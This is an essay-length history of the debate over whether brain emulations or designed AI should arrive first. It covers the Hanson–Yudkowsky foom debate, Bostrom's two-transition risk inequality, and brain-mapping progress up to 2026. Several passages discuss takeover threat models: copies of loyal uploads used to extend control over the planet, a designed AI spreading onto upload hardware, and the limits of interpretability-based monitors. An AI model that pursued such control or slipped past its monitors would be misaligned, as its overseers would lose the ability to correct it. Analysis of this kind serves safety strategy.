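In 1999 and 2000, Yudkowsky preferred designed AI to uploads mainly because he thought it could arrive sooner. He could put speed first because he believed that intelligence was altruistic by default. When he gave up that belief, he no longer saw AI's early arrival as good in itself, and he and others began to ask which order of arrival was safer.

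### From default benevolence to Friendly AI

The change began with a paper on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, told the Extropians list that this "small subpaper" had taken him eight months and grown to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the document it belonged to. The version published later that year, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), describes the design features he now thought an AI would need to be benevolent.

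He was still fairly optimistic. In *What is Friendly AI?*, he wrote that builders would not need endless safeguards, because they would be creating the AI's nature, not restraining an existing one. Extra restraints would be working against resistance that wasn't there. But if the AI ever stopped wanting to be Friendly, he wrote, "you've already lost." His argument against endless safeguards removes only the fear of built-in hostility. The AI would have no built-in kindness either, so everything would depend on its designers.

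This made the choice between the two paths harder. If engineers can give a mind any nature they like, they don't need to start with a human one, which has an evolved taste for power. But if they can't, an uploaded person looks much safer than a designed machine, because we already know what faults people have. Uploads had therefore gained some appeal since 1999, at least for anyone who doubted that engineers would learn to do this in time.

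Yudkowsky (2006) had lost most of his earlier cheerfulness about AI when he drafted a chapter on it for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He thought the greatest danger was that people would decide too early that they understood AI. He argued that a machine could kill people without hating them, since they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky considered the proposal to scan people first and then slowly make them smarter. He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, so that nobody would grow attached to an option that didn't exist. A computer that reproduces every relevant accident of biology has to be much more powerful than the brain it copies. Researchers would have years of detailed pictures of neural circuits to learn from before anyone could scan a brain that finely. Making the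 upload smarter would require an excellent understanding of how brains produce intelligence. Each of these advances would also help someone build an AI, and he thought it implausible that nobody would build one.

He compared the proposal to gradually enlarging a living bird, without killing it, until it was as big and as fast as a Boeing 747. He argued that it would be easier to build the airplane. The comparison works well against superhuman uploads, but a team that only wants more researchers could use many uploads of ordinary ability. Hanson and his critics took up this possibility in 2008.

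### Could the first team pull far ahead?

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sudden takeoffs on the blog they shared, *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments ("foom" is slang for a mind improving itself explosively). Carl Shulman, a guest who later wrote for Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, made most of the case against Hanson on uploads. Hanson called uploads "bots" and then "ems", short for emulations. By then the technology was usually called "whole brain emulation".

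Hanson expected several teams to race to market. The first to make a faithful upload might not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell might not be the first to make them cheaply, since most of the savings would come from thousands of small improvements that competitors could copy. The winner might earn trillions, and its country might dominate the world as Britain did during the Industrial Revolution. But without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, he could not see how the leader could get far enough ahead to take over. Humans had left chimpanzees behind because chimpanzees couldn't copy human inventions, but the first farmers and factory owners had much smaller leads because their neighbors could copy them.

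Shulman thought uploads would change how research itself worked. As soon as an upload costs less to run than an engineer earns, a project can use copies of its own engineers to improve the uploading software. He described the feedback with a simple relation:

knowledge gained per year = hardware × researchers that each unit of hardware can run

The second factor rises as knowledge accumulates. As an invented example, suppose 5,000 people have worked for ten years, or 50,000 researcher-years, to make uploads affordable. If the project then acquires enough hardware to run a million copies, they can do the same amount of work in 18 days. If that work makes the software twice as efficient, the same hardware can run two million copies to work on the next improvement.

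As in Hanson and Yudkowsky's 1998 argument, what happens next depends on how quickly the problems get harder. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, efficiency doubles every 18 days. If it takes four times as much, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is steady on any amount of hardware, so Shulman wasn't quite right when he claimed that steady doubling would require a different relation between knowledge and efficiency for every amount of hardware. But this doesn't help Hanson much, since ten times as much hardware would still cut 18 days to less than two.

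Hanson accused Shulman of "a basic economic confusion". He argued that an upload doing research for its owner can't work for a paying customer at the same time, so its real cost to the owner is the fee the customer would have paid. A team that is good at making uploads therefore has no special advantage in improving them. The economist James Miller, another guest, added that a rival with worse uploads could borrow as much as it needed if investors expected it to succeed eventually. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its researchers wholesale while everyone else pays retail, and that this advantage grows over time.

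Hanson's point holds if the leader can rent out every copy at the going wage. A project that keeps its success secret can't do this, so it gives up little income by using its copies for research. Its rivals can't hire the uploads either, even if they can borrow money. The disagreement therefore depended on how long a team could keep its success secret. Shulman thought companies and armies quite often kept secrets for a few months, and on the invented figures above, that is long enough for several doublings.

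He also suggested ways to get the hardware. A government could hand over its country's server farms. A private firm could have fast uploads write music, games and books, sell these online without saying that uploads had made them, and spend the money on computers. It might also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires. But he thought it absurd to suppose that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

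Miller's own scenario makes secrecy less likely. He imagined a group that wants a place in history and spends $300 million on a thousand hours of rented computing. Its upload thinks at a tenth of human speed and earns nothing. But everyone then knows what is coming, years before uploads are cheap enough to matter, so rivals have time to catch up. Miller still expected the American and Chinese militaries to race, each taking safety risks that both would rather avoid.

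Hanson complained that his critics kept assuming total war and then presenting it as a conclusion. He argued that uploads would displace competitors by lowering costs, as many technologies do, and were "nothing like nukes, which are only good for war". Shulman denied thinking that peace was impossible. He wanted treaties with inspections, worked out before anyone had a lead worth fighting over.

### An organization made of copies

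Shulman's most original argument was about loyalty. Organizations spend a great deal of effort getting people with different aims to work together, but copies of one person begin with the same aims. He described how a national project might use this. It would scan a few people chosen for intelligence, expertise and loyalty, then test the copies exhaustively, some of them to destruction. It would save the versions that passed and regularly replace working copies with saved ones so that their values had no time to drift. Earlier versions would check any proposed change to later ones. With billions of years of skilled labor from such minds, the project could extend its control over the whole planet.

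Hanson was unimpressed, asking, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Twins are a weak comparison because they have lived separate lives since birth, while a copy restored this morning has had only a few hours to diverge. Factions are a better comparison, because copies in charge of different continents would learn different things and develop different goals. Restoring them from a saved version would undo this but also erase what they had learned, so the organization would have to keep choosing between loyal copies and experienced ones.

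Shulman also used loyalty to attack Hanson's scenario. He imagined a Google server farm that houses millions of copies of a programmer named Alice. A new programming language makes their skills obsolete, and copies of Bob, who knows the language, offer to work for less. The Alices can no longer pay their rent and are about to be erased. If they would resist, they and millions of others in the same position could take the property of the humans who live off their work. If they would accept erasure, uploads must be very obedient, and a government could use equally obedient ones to conquer the world.

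Hanson replied that poor societies had often accepted early death and enormous inequality without being totalitarian. He added that lenders could fit bodies with devices that disabled them if the rent went unpaid, or promise old copies a cheap retirement at very slow speed. I think Hanson could have drawn more directly on the difference between Shulman's two cases, because a tenant who accepts an eviction order may still refuse to join a coup. But Shulman's argument required only that one government find people who would do both, and that government could search a large population for them.

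Shulman developed the idea in a paper for the Singularity Institute, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He argued that competition would favor groups of related uploads whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, but they might also solve global coordination problems that ordinary governments can't.

Hanson (2012) gives a gentler version in a talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*. He describes a firm of 341 people in which every manager has four subordinates. The top three levels hold 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 managers, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another. One upload running 21 times as fast could do all 21 jobs with fewer meetings. A firm run this way would be easier to coordinate, and so would an army. People who trusted uploads because they would be human had mostly been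 picturing separate individuals, whose ambitions other people would check.

### The case for putting uploads first

Many people in this circle nevertheless thought it would be safer for uploads to come first. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll, taken at a workshop connected with the 2009 Singularity Summit, held this view. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a later name for roughly what the 1990s writers wanted to design.) The participants were presumably enthusiasts, so the poll shows little beyond the view's popularity in this circle.

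In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon treated uploads as a stage on the way to designed AI. If human researchers can design an AI, uploaded researchers can do it faster, so uploads soon lead to designed AI unless somebody halts the research. The useful question was whether people would handle the arrival of designed AI better if uploads already existed.

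She thought they probably would. Psychologists already know a good deal about people, so a project could choose its candidates and write its rules before the technology arrived. Uploads might also allow more time to design a safe AI. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before any other country. If a country with the same lead in uploading ran its uploaded researchers a thousand times faster than normal, they would have four thousand years to work on the design before a rival caught up. Since uploads could live indefinitely, they might also be more patient.

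She also argued that faster computers would speed up the uploads along with the AI programs they were studying, so the programs would not seem to get ahead of them. This would make a dangerous program easier to watch, but it would also make research seem slower to the uploads. An experiment that takes a computer one week lasts about 19 years for someone who thinks a thousand times faster than a human. The four thousand years would be good for theory but would allow only about two hundred such experiments in a row, although the team could run many at once.

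The main objection is that work toward uploading could produce a different kind of AI first. Salamon said uploading needs hardware, brain imaging, and the neuroscience to interpret the images. All three could also speed up neuromorphic AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without copying any particular person. Merkle had expected something like this in 1989 and counted it as a benefit. For those who worried about safety, it could be the worst outcome, because such a mind would have neither a particular person's values nor a design that its makers fully understood. Salamon said she was least sure about whether anyone could make uploads come first.

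### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its 2011 summit. Participants estimated a roughly 14% chance of a "win" if AI designed from scratch came first, but their best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate the technologies behind uploading.

The workshop's report calls timing the tiebreaker, so the other arguments must have been fairly even. The group thought that work on uploading would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that an earlier date would lower the chance of a win. The report also acknowledges many shortcomings in how the organizers collected the estimates, and presents neuromorphic AI as likely to arrive before uploads.

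Readers took up these conclusions in a 2012 online discussion, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. Wei Dai, a programmer, asked whether the same reasoning implied that people should not speed up designed AI, and a member of the institute said it did. Dai was more pessimistic about AI than the workshop participants and wondered whether their 14% figure included partial wins, such as a universe filled with mindless pleasure. Dai wanted uploads first and had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of rational choice, for fear of helping the wrong kind of AI.

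Another participant asked what uploads would change, since researchers working on unsafe AI would gain the same thousands of years of thinking time as those working on safe AI. Dai replied that safe AI is much harder to build, so its supporters need a large lead in talent and money before uploading exists. Once it does, a small lead in uploading might be enough, because whoever controlled the uploads would already have most of what a reckless AI could offer and could take time to think. This hope is reasonable if one cautious group gets control, but much weaker in Hanson's world of competing firms.

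### Two transitions or one

Bostrom described the main difficulty in *Superintelligence* (2014). Uploads would go on to build designed AI, so a world that gets uploads first has to survive two dangerous transitions. People usually compared the danger of uploads with the danger of designed AI as if humanity would face only one of them.

Let *e* be the risk of catastrophe from uploads, *b* the risk from the designed AI that follows them, and *a* the risk if designed AI comes first. The later AI can do its damage only if the world has survived the uploads, which happens with probability 1 − *e*. Uploads first is therefore safer only when

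*e* + (1 − *e*)*b* < *a*

Some invented figures show how this works. The last row uses the workshop's estimate, with everything short of a win counted as a catastrophe, so *a* is 86%.

| Situation | *e* | *b* | Total risk, uploads first | *a* (risk, AI first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads don't make AI any safer | 10% | 35% | 41.5% | 35% |
| Uploads help a little | 10% | 30% | 37% | 35% |
| Uploads help a lot | 10% | 20% | 28% | 35% |
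| AI is very dangerous on either path | 30% | 75% | 82.5% | 86% |

In the first two rows, uploads are far less dangerous than AI, but wanting them first is still a mistake. To offset their own risk, they would have to reduce the later risk from 35% to below about 28%. In the last row, uploads are three times as dangerous, but a modest reduction in the later risk is enough to justify them. People who are more pessimistic about AI safety can therefore accept the risks of uploading more easily.

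The inequality also leaves out the chance that an attempt to get uploads first will fail. Suppose the attempt sometimes produces neuromorphic AI instead, which carries a 50% risk. With the figures in the third row, where uploads help a lot, the attempt stops being worthwhile once the chance of producing neuromorphic AI passes about 32%. The workshop participants thought neuromorphic AI was likely to come first, which explains why they advised against a push for uploads despite being so pessimistic about designed AI.

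Bostrom's conclusion was just as guarded. He thought the case for promoting uploads was strong only for someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, expected the two technologies to arrive at nearly the same time by default, and was not too worried about neuromorphic AI, competition among many powers or the second transition. The timing matters because a little extra funding won't change the order if the technologies are going to arrive decades apart.

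It also isn't obvious that *b* would be lower than *a*. Uploads could give the problem more thought, but a world that runs billions of them must have an enormous number of computers. The first designed AI could spread onto them, which might make the second transition much more abrupt than the first.

### Hanson's *The Age of Em*

Hanson continued to treat the order of arrival as a forecasting question. *The Age of Em* (2016) expands his 1994 essay into a book-length description of a world run by uploads. He still expected uploads before designed AI, and now supported this with a rough estimate. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialties had come in the past twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability. At that rate the whole distance would take two to four centuries, while he thought uploads might arrive within about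 one century. The estimate assumes steady progress, although the book is about a sudden change.

His 2012 talk contained many of the details. A plumber, for example, could start the day by splitting into a thousand copies, each of which does a two-hour job. All but one then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers a life of leisure, although about 99% of the hours his copies live through are spent working.

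As in the 1994 essay, humans would live on their investments. Hanson now compared them to retirees, whom younger people could kill and rob but don't. Shulman had given a reason to doubt that humans would be as safe in 2008, pointing out that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved the murder and robbery of an unusually prosperous minority. Retirees are also the parents of the people who support them, and most people expect to retire one day, whereas no upload would expect to become a biological human.

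With the book in draft, Hanson turned to designed AI. In a 2015 proposal, George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, he asked for three years of funding to study what would happen if human-level AI grew out of the steady accumulation of ordinary software. He gave a reason to expect smoother change from this than from uploads. A nearly finished upload is worth very little, so uploads would become valuable almost at once, a transition he called "especially jerky and disruptive". Software is useful well before it reaches the human level, so people would have time to see its effects and adjust. Anyone who thinks sudden change is dangerous could use this as an argument for AI first, though Hanson did not present it as one.

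He never joined those who wanted to choose which came first for safety reasons. In a 2023 essay for *Quillette*, he asked readers to think of advanced AIs as a kind of descendant, much as Moravec had.

### The proposals since 2023

Rapid progress in AI revived the idea of hurrying uploads. In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, which had promoted nanotechnology in the 1980s, brought researchers to Oxford for a meeting led by Allison Duettmann of the institute and Anders Sandberg, the transhumanist who had disputed Moravec's estimate in 1998. The institute reported on the meeting in *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). The agenda, in its *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023), includes a talk on rethinking uploading given ten-year AI timelines.

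Duettmann and Sandberg held another workshop in Berkeley the next year and stated the aim openly. The announcement, Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), raises the possibility of speeding up emulation and brain-computer interfaces enough for human-aligned software minds to exist before AGI. The program also had a section on "lo-fi" approaches, which aim for a cheaper, rougher imitation of a brain, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024). A rough copy might come sooner, but it weakens the main reason for wanting uploads, that they would have a real person's values.

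The announcement of another meeting, Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop*, lists insights into building "more human-like AGI" among the possible benefits, but the 2011 participants had treated brain-inspired AI as a reason not to pursue uploading. The organizers may have judged that AI based on the brain would be safer than the kind companies were already building. That view is defensible now that the alternative is no longer a carefully designed Friendly AI.

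Others proposed making living humans smarter. In December 2023 a writer who goes by GeneSmith and a co-author argued on LessWrong that gene editing might make adults considerably more intelligent, and hoped that such people could help solve AI safety. Yudkowsky had come to a similar hope. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to developing superhuman AI and saw smarter humans as one of the better ways forward during the halt.

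The most detailed reply came in 2026, in a LessWrong post called *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Its author expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and thinks uploads will need at least another year after that even with superintelligent help. (The author wrote the post with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, which produced most of the cost appendices, and describes those estimates as rough.)

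Cost is a large part of the objection. The author estimates that one upload would occupy the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at $40,000 an hour, and run at most about five times as fast as a person. An hour of its thought would then cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. One percent of the world's AI computing power in 2026 would support about twenty uploads, while Shulman's argument depends on having closer to a million. At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would provide twenty years of thinking time, not four thousand. These figures describe the first uploads on existing chips, and both the uploads and the chips could improve a great deal, but the case for uploads first depends on the early ones being useful quickly.

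The author also questions whether an upload would be trustworthy. Common drugs and small genetic differences change how people learn and feel, so an upload with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change could end up effectively drunk or insane. Making it superhuman would disturb it far more. Engineers can inspect the internal states of an AI, and by then they will have put much more effort into testing one. But they can read every number in a network and still not know its goals, and people have much more practice at judging other people.

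The author finds one situation in which uploads might help, a worldwide moratorium on AI that lasts long enough for someone to build them. Early spending would then matter only if it brought uploads forward from just after the moratorium's collapse to just before it. The post puts the gain from $100 million at about 0.3 months. Suppose that uploads take 12 months to build and that the moratorium is equally likely to fail in any month, with an expected life of 12 months, which is the most favorable case. It survives the first 12 months with a probability of about 37%, and then has a 2.5% chance of failing in the next 0.3 months:

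0.37 × 0.025 ≈ 0.9%

The author cuts this to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, estimates a 1% chance that such a moratorium happens and the uploads are useful, and assumes that having them in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for $100 million.

The 1% and the ten points are guesses, and raising both several times over would give a much larger answer. The argument about timing is harder to dispute. The author says that working out how neurons change over hours and days will require AI of nearly human ability. A moratorium meant to let uploads come first would have to permit that AI, keep it working on neuroscience, and stop everyone from using it to build better AI.

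## How brain mapping and AI turned out, 1989 to 2026

AI came before uploads. By December 2026, AI systems were writing software and proving theorems, but nobody had uploaded a person, a mouse or even a worm. Merkle's forecasts about brains are still worth checking because he gave sizes, dates and prices, and because the causes of his error affect how long uploads are likely to take.

### How far the maps got

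In 1989 Merkle hoped that within about ten years a program would map a cube of brain tissue 100 microns wide without human help. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* he also urged researchers to start at once on something small, such as one region of cortex or the whole nervous system of a fruit fly or a grasshopper. He expected the human brain to follow between 1999 and 2009.

The roundworm was the only animal whose nervous system anyone had mapped completely. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the latest assessment of the whole field, the mapmakers tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it too weak, and traced the cells on printed micrographs with colored pens. The work took 15 years. They had to combine sections from five animals, so the map doesn't show the wiring of any one worm. The next map in the report's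 list is a 2011 revision of the worm map, by which time all of Merkle's dates had passed.

Mapping then sped up. The laboratory that had mapped the worm helped to map a fly larva, an adult female fly's brain and, in September 2026, a male fly's brain and nerve cord, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the male fly map as the largest brain map yet. Work on mammal brains has covered only samples. Princeton University (2025) announced a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain with more than half a billion connections, and other researchers have imaged a human sample of about the same size.

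| Tissue | Neurons | Year | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole roundworm | 302 | 1986 | Complete, but a composite of five animals |
| Fruit fly larva | about 3,000 | 2023 | Complete |
| Adult female fly, brain | about 140,000 | 2024 | Complete |
| Human cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | about 16,000 | 2024 | People have fully checked 104 neurons |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | about 120,000 | 2025 | People are checking a small fraction |
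| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 2026 | Complete |

The map of the fly brain came 35 years after Merkle suggested it, and the human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. The mouse sample has a thousand times the volume of Merkle's cube, but he had wanted a program that worked without human help, and people still correct the results. Mapping the male fly took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, or about half an hour per neuron, even with AI doing most of the tracing. At the same rate, mapping a human brain would take 23 million years of labor.

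### What a mouse or a human would cost

Merkle's physical estimates have held up well. His figure for the raw image of a human brain comes to 1.25 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes at the same resolution.

He was much too hopeful about checking the results and had budgeted nothing for it. In 2023 Wellcome, a British medical charity, published a study of what it would take to map a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the study estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Labor would make up more than nine tenths of the cost. The whole job might take 17 years.

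The microscopes would also be slower than Merkle assumed. Wellcome's plan for a mouse brain has 20 microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume, so it would need about 270,000 microscope-years. Merkle had allowed 3,000, but he was counting on spinning discs and moving beams that nobody had built.

Schons, a co-author of the 2025 assessment, found brain emulation absurd when he saw Wellcome's figures, but he now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million by combining three recent advances. The first is expansion microscopy, which uses a polymer to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can see the connections. The second is protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own color, so that a broken fiber can easily be matched with its other half.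 The third is PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that speeds up proofreading to about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, Merkle's cube would take 15 hours and a whole mouse brain more than seven million hours.

E11 Bio (2024), the nonprofit that developed the barcodes, expects its method to cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least a hundredfold. That would lower Wellcome's estimate to roughly Schons's. But E11 Bio is making a forecast about its own method, and nobody has yet used it to map a whole mouse brain.

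Dividing each estimate by the number of neurons shows how far the price has to fall:

| Basis | Cost per neuron | Human brain of 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle's budget | about 1 cent | $1 billion |
| Schons's route for the mouse | about $1.40 | about $120 billion |
| Recent work on zebrafish larvae | about $100 | about $8.6 trillion |
| The original worm | about $16,500 | about $1,400 trillion |

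The last three human figures come from simple multiplication. They are probably too low, since human neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish's. Viren Jain, who works on brain mapping at Google, guessed in Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* that mapping a human brain with existing technology might take "billions of dollars and hundreds of years". His time estimate seems more realistic than his cost estimate.

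The cost of mapping each neuron fell about 165-fold between the worm and the zebrafish, over roughly four decades. Merkle had relied on the falling price of computing, but cheaper chips had a limited effect as long as people had to check the maps by hand. The recent drop came largely from AI that traces cells, so progress in brain mapping now follows progress in AI.

### What counts as an emulation

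As Merkle knew, a brain map is only a description, and somebody has to turn it into a working model. In 2007 he and Hanson attended a workshop in Oxford on how to do this. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which researchers still use for its definitions.

They describe a brain as a system whose state *x* changes from moment to moment under a rule *f*, depending on its inputs *I*, and which produces outputs through another rule *g*:

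*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), output = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original system for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It is an emulation if it also follows the same internal rule *f*. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so no model would meet this strict standard for long, a problem Moss had raised on the Extropians list in 1998. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise.

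How much detail an emulation needs depends on its purpose. An emulation of an old computer can ignore the electronics if it only has to give the result of a calculation, but reproducing an analog video effect may require modeling the circuits. Different parts of a brain might also need different amounts of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a brain emulation from a mind emulation, which is accurate enough to produce a mind, and from a person emulation, which reproduces a particular mind. The uploads discussed in the 1990s were all supposed to be person emulations.

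Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful than most of the 1990s writers about what they didn't know. They borrowed a rule from Nick Szabo, another Extropian, that anyone who designs a technology on paper should also list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them.

Zanichelli and colleagues have since defined a set of scales for how detailed a brain model is. A model's connections can be random or follow a verified map, and they can be fixed or grow and disappear with experience. The model can have one type of neuron or many. It can leave out the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave, or include several that interact. It must have at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons to count as a whole brain. They graded the existing models in a similar way and found none that scored well on everything.

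### Worms, flies and a rough human

Schons notes that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. Hardware has therefore not been the obstacle for almost forty years, but there is still no faithful emulation of the worm.

Researchers still lack data on what each cell does. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes, because its head swings around too fast for software to follow the cells. The wiring map can't replace this data, because signals often take paths that the wiring doesn't predict. One team found this by activating neurons with light and measuring how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. Many of the unpredicted signals travel as chemicals released outside the synapses.

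OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but its builders had to guess many properties of its cells from other species, and the body sends nothing back to the nervous system. A 2024 model, BAAIWorm, does connect brain, body and surroundings, and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. Other researchers have trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of simulating the biology. These networks can predict the cells' activity for about 20 seconds.

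Work on flies has gone better. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley ran a model of all 140,000 or so neurons in a female fly's brain, connected as they are in a real fly. When they sent a sugar signal to the model's taste neurons, activity spread to the cells that control feeding, much as it does in a living one. The model also reproduced part of the circuit for grooming. But most of it stayed inactive throughout, and it couldn't fly, court or learn.

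In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of the same kind to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The connections never change, so the fly can't form memories. This is a serious gap for uploading people, since an upload like Hanson's contract lawyer would need to remember her clients. The result is still striking because it shows that wiring and very crude cells are enough for some recognizable behavior.

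The largest brain model has as many neurons as a human brain but is the least informative about uploading. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, taking ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain activity. The team guessed the connections from a hospital-style scan of one member's head, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The work showed that computers can handle a model of this size. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, it is a simulation rather than an emulation, and it captures little of the scanned person's brain.

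Recording is the hardest part to scale up. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would take 1.7 × 10¹³ measurements a second. The best optical methods manage about 2 × 10⁷, in mice with part of the skull open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. They want researchers to measure everything in worms, fish and flies, learn how a cell's structure and chemistry determine its behavior, and apply those rules to maps of larger brains. This is Hanson's plan of modeling the pieces separately. Nobody knows yet whether rules learned from such small animals will apply to humans.

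Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, according to the assessment's estimate, and this may explain the slow progress as much as the technical problems do. Schons thinks a fly or fish emulation could come within years and a human one within a few decades. If he is right, Yudkowsky's date of 2040 for the first upload could prove fairly accurate.

Interest is also growing in a shortcut, which is to train a model to match recordings of brain activity. In November 2026 Stanford announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the twin will learn from data collected over five years. Critics question whether it is feasible or useful. Such a model could predict a brain's activity without sharing its internal workings, and in that respect it would resemble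 existing AI.

### AI by training

The 1990s writers expected engineers to write a mind, evolve one, or copy one from a brain. The method that worked was training large neural networks on text and other material people had produced. A network starts as billions of adjustable numbers. Software gives it a passage with the next word hidden, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its next prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, further training rewards the network for useful answers and completed tasks.

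Neither camp described this. Bostrom came closest in 1998 with his network that would learn like an infant, but he expected neuroscientists to work out the brain's learning rules first. Moravec expected robots to master sight and movement first and to reason like people only after 2030. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, an Anthropic AI that has no body. Understanding AI reported the proof that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

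Hanson's 2016 forecast of two to four centuries did worst. Yudkowsky's date of 2020 for superhuman AI was too early, but by years.

Max More, the founder of the Extropians, has become cautious. *A conversation with Max More*, by Prisco, reports that he doubts language models will lead to superintelligence, or solve problems like aging any time soon. Prisco, however, now finds the old Extropian timelines less unrealistic than he used to. More may be right about aging, because experiments on it take years. His doubt about the models is harder to defend after the Riemann proof, although their abilities remain uneven and proving a theorem does not amount to superintelligence.

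Trained AI works without anyone understanding it, as an upload would. The engineers who train a network know the training procedure and can read every number in the result, but the numbers alone don't show how the network works. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. His team at Anthropic, which studies how networks work inside, has moved away from that goal toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

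In 1999 Yudkowsky said he would not trust any mind unless he could see its source code. A trained network is less transparent than he wanted, but far more transparent than a brain. Its makers can record every unit at every step, rerun the same step as often as they like, and change a single number to see what happens, which nobody can do with even half of a worm's nervous system.

A trained network learns from the writing of millions of people and can imitate many of them, but unlike an upload, it is not a copy of anyone. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but the diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. If asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, the model would probably make something up.

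Some Extropians had hoped to get around this. Prisco still likes the idea of "soft uploading", in which a person leaves behind detailed digital records and a superintelligent AI later uses them to reconstruct the person. More records would make a better imitation, but I can't see how anyone would check the parts the records don't cover, since the only person who could confirm them would be dead.

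### No assemblers

Neither brain mapping nor AI used molecular nanotechnology. Brain mappers either slice tissue with knives and image it with electron beams, or swell it with an absorbent material similar to the one in diapers and image it with light. AI companies train their networks on chips descended from the ones Merkle priced in 1989. In 1995 Drexler, Szabo and five other Extropians published their best estimates of when people would have indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids, but no such machines exist yet.

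AI has advanced, but nobody has built an assembler. Merkle was therefore right to leave assemblers out of his calculation, even though his dates were wrong. Their absence is a bigger problem for Bostrom's 24-hour Singularity, which needed them, and for Yudkowsky's case for hurrying AI to prevent a nanotechnology war.

### How fast it is going

The best public evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development comes from METR, an independent evaluator that Anthropic allowed to examine internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

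This is the feedback that Yudkowsky expected from a seed AI and Shulman from uploaded engineers, but it is much slower than in the forecasts that made the idea famous, where the decisive change took hours or days. A single measured doubling can't show whether another will follow sooner, later or not at all, so Hanson could still be right that harder problems use up the gains.

The estimate has limits. Well-specified tasks are the easiest for AI to improve at because they have a clear measure of success. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust.
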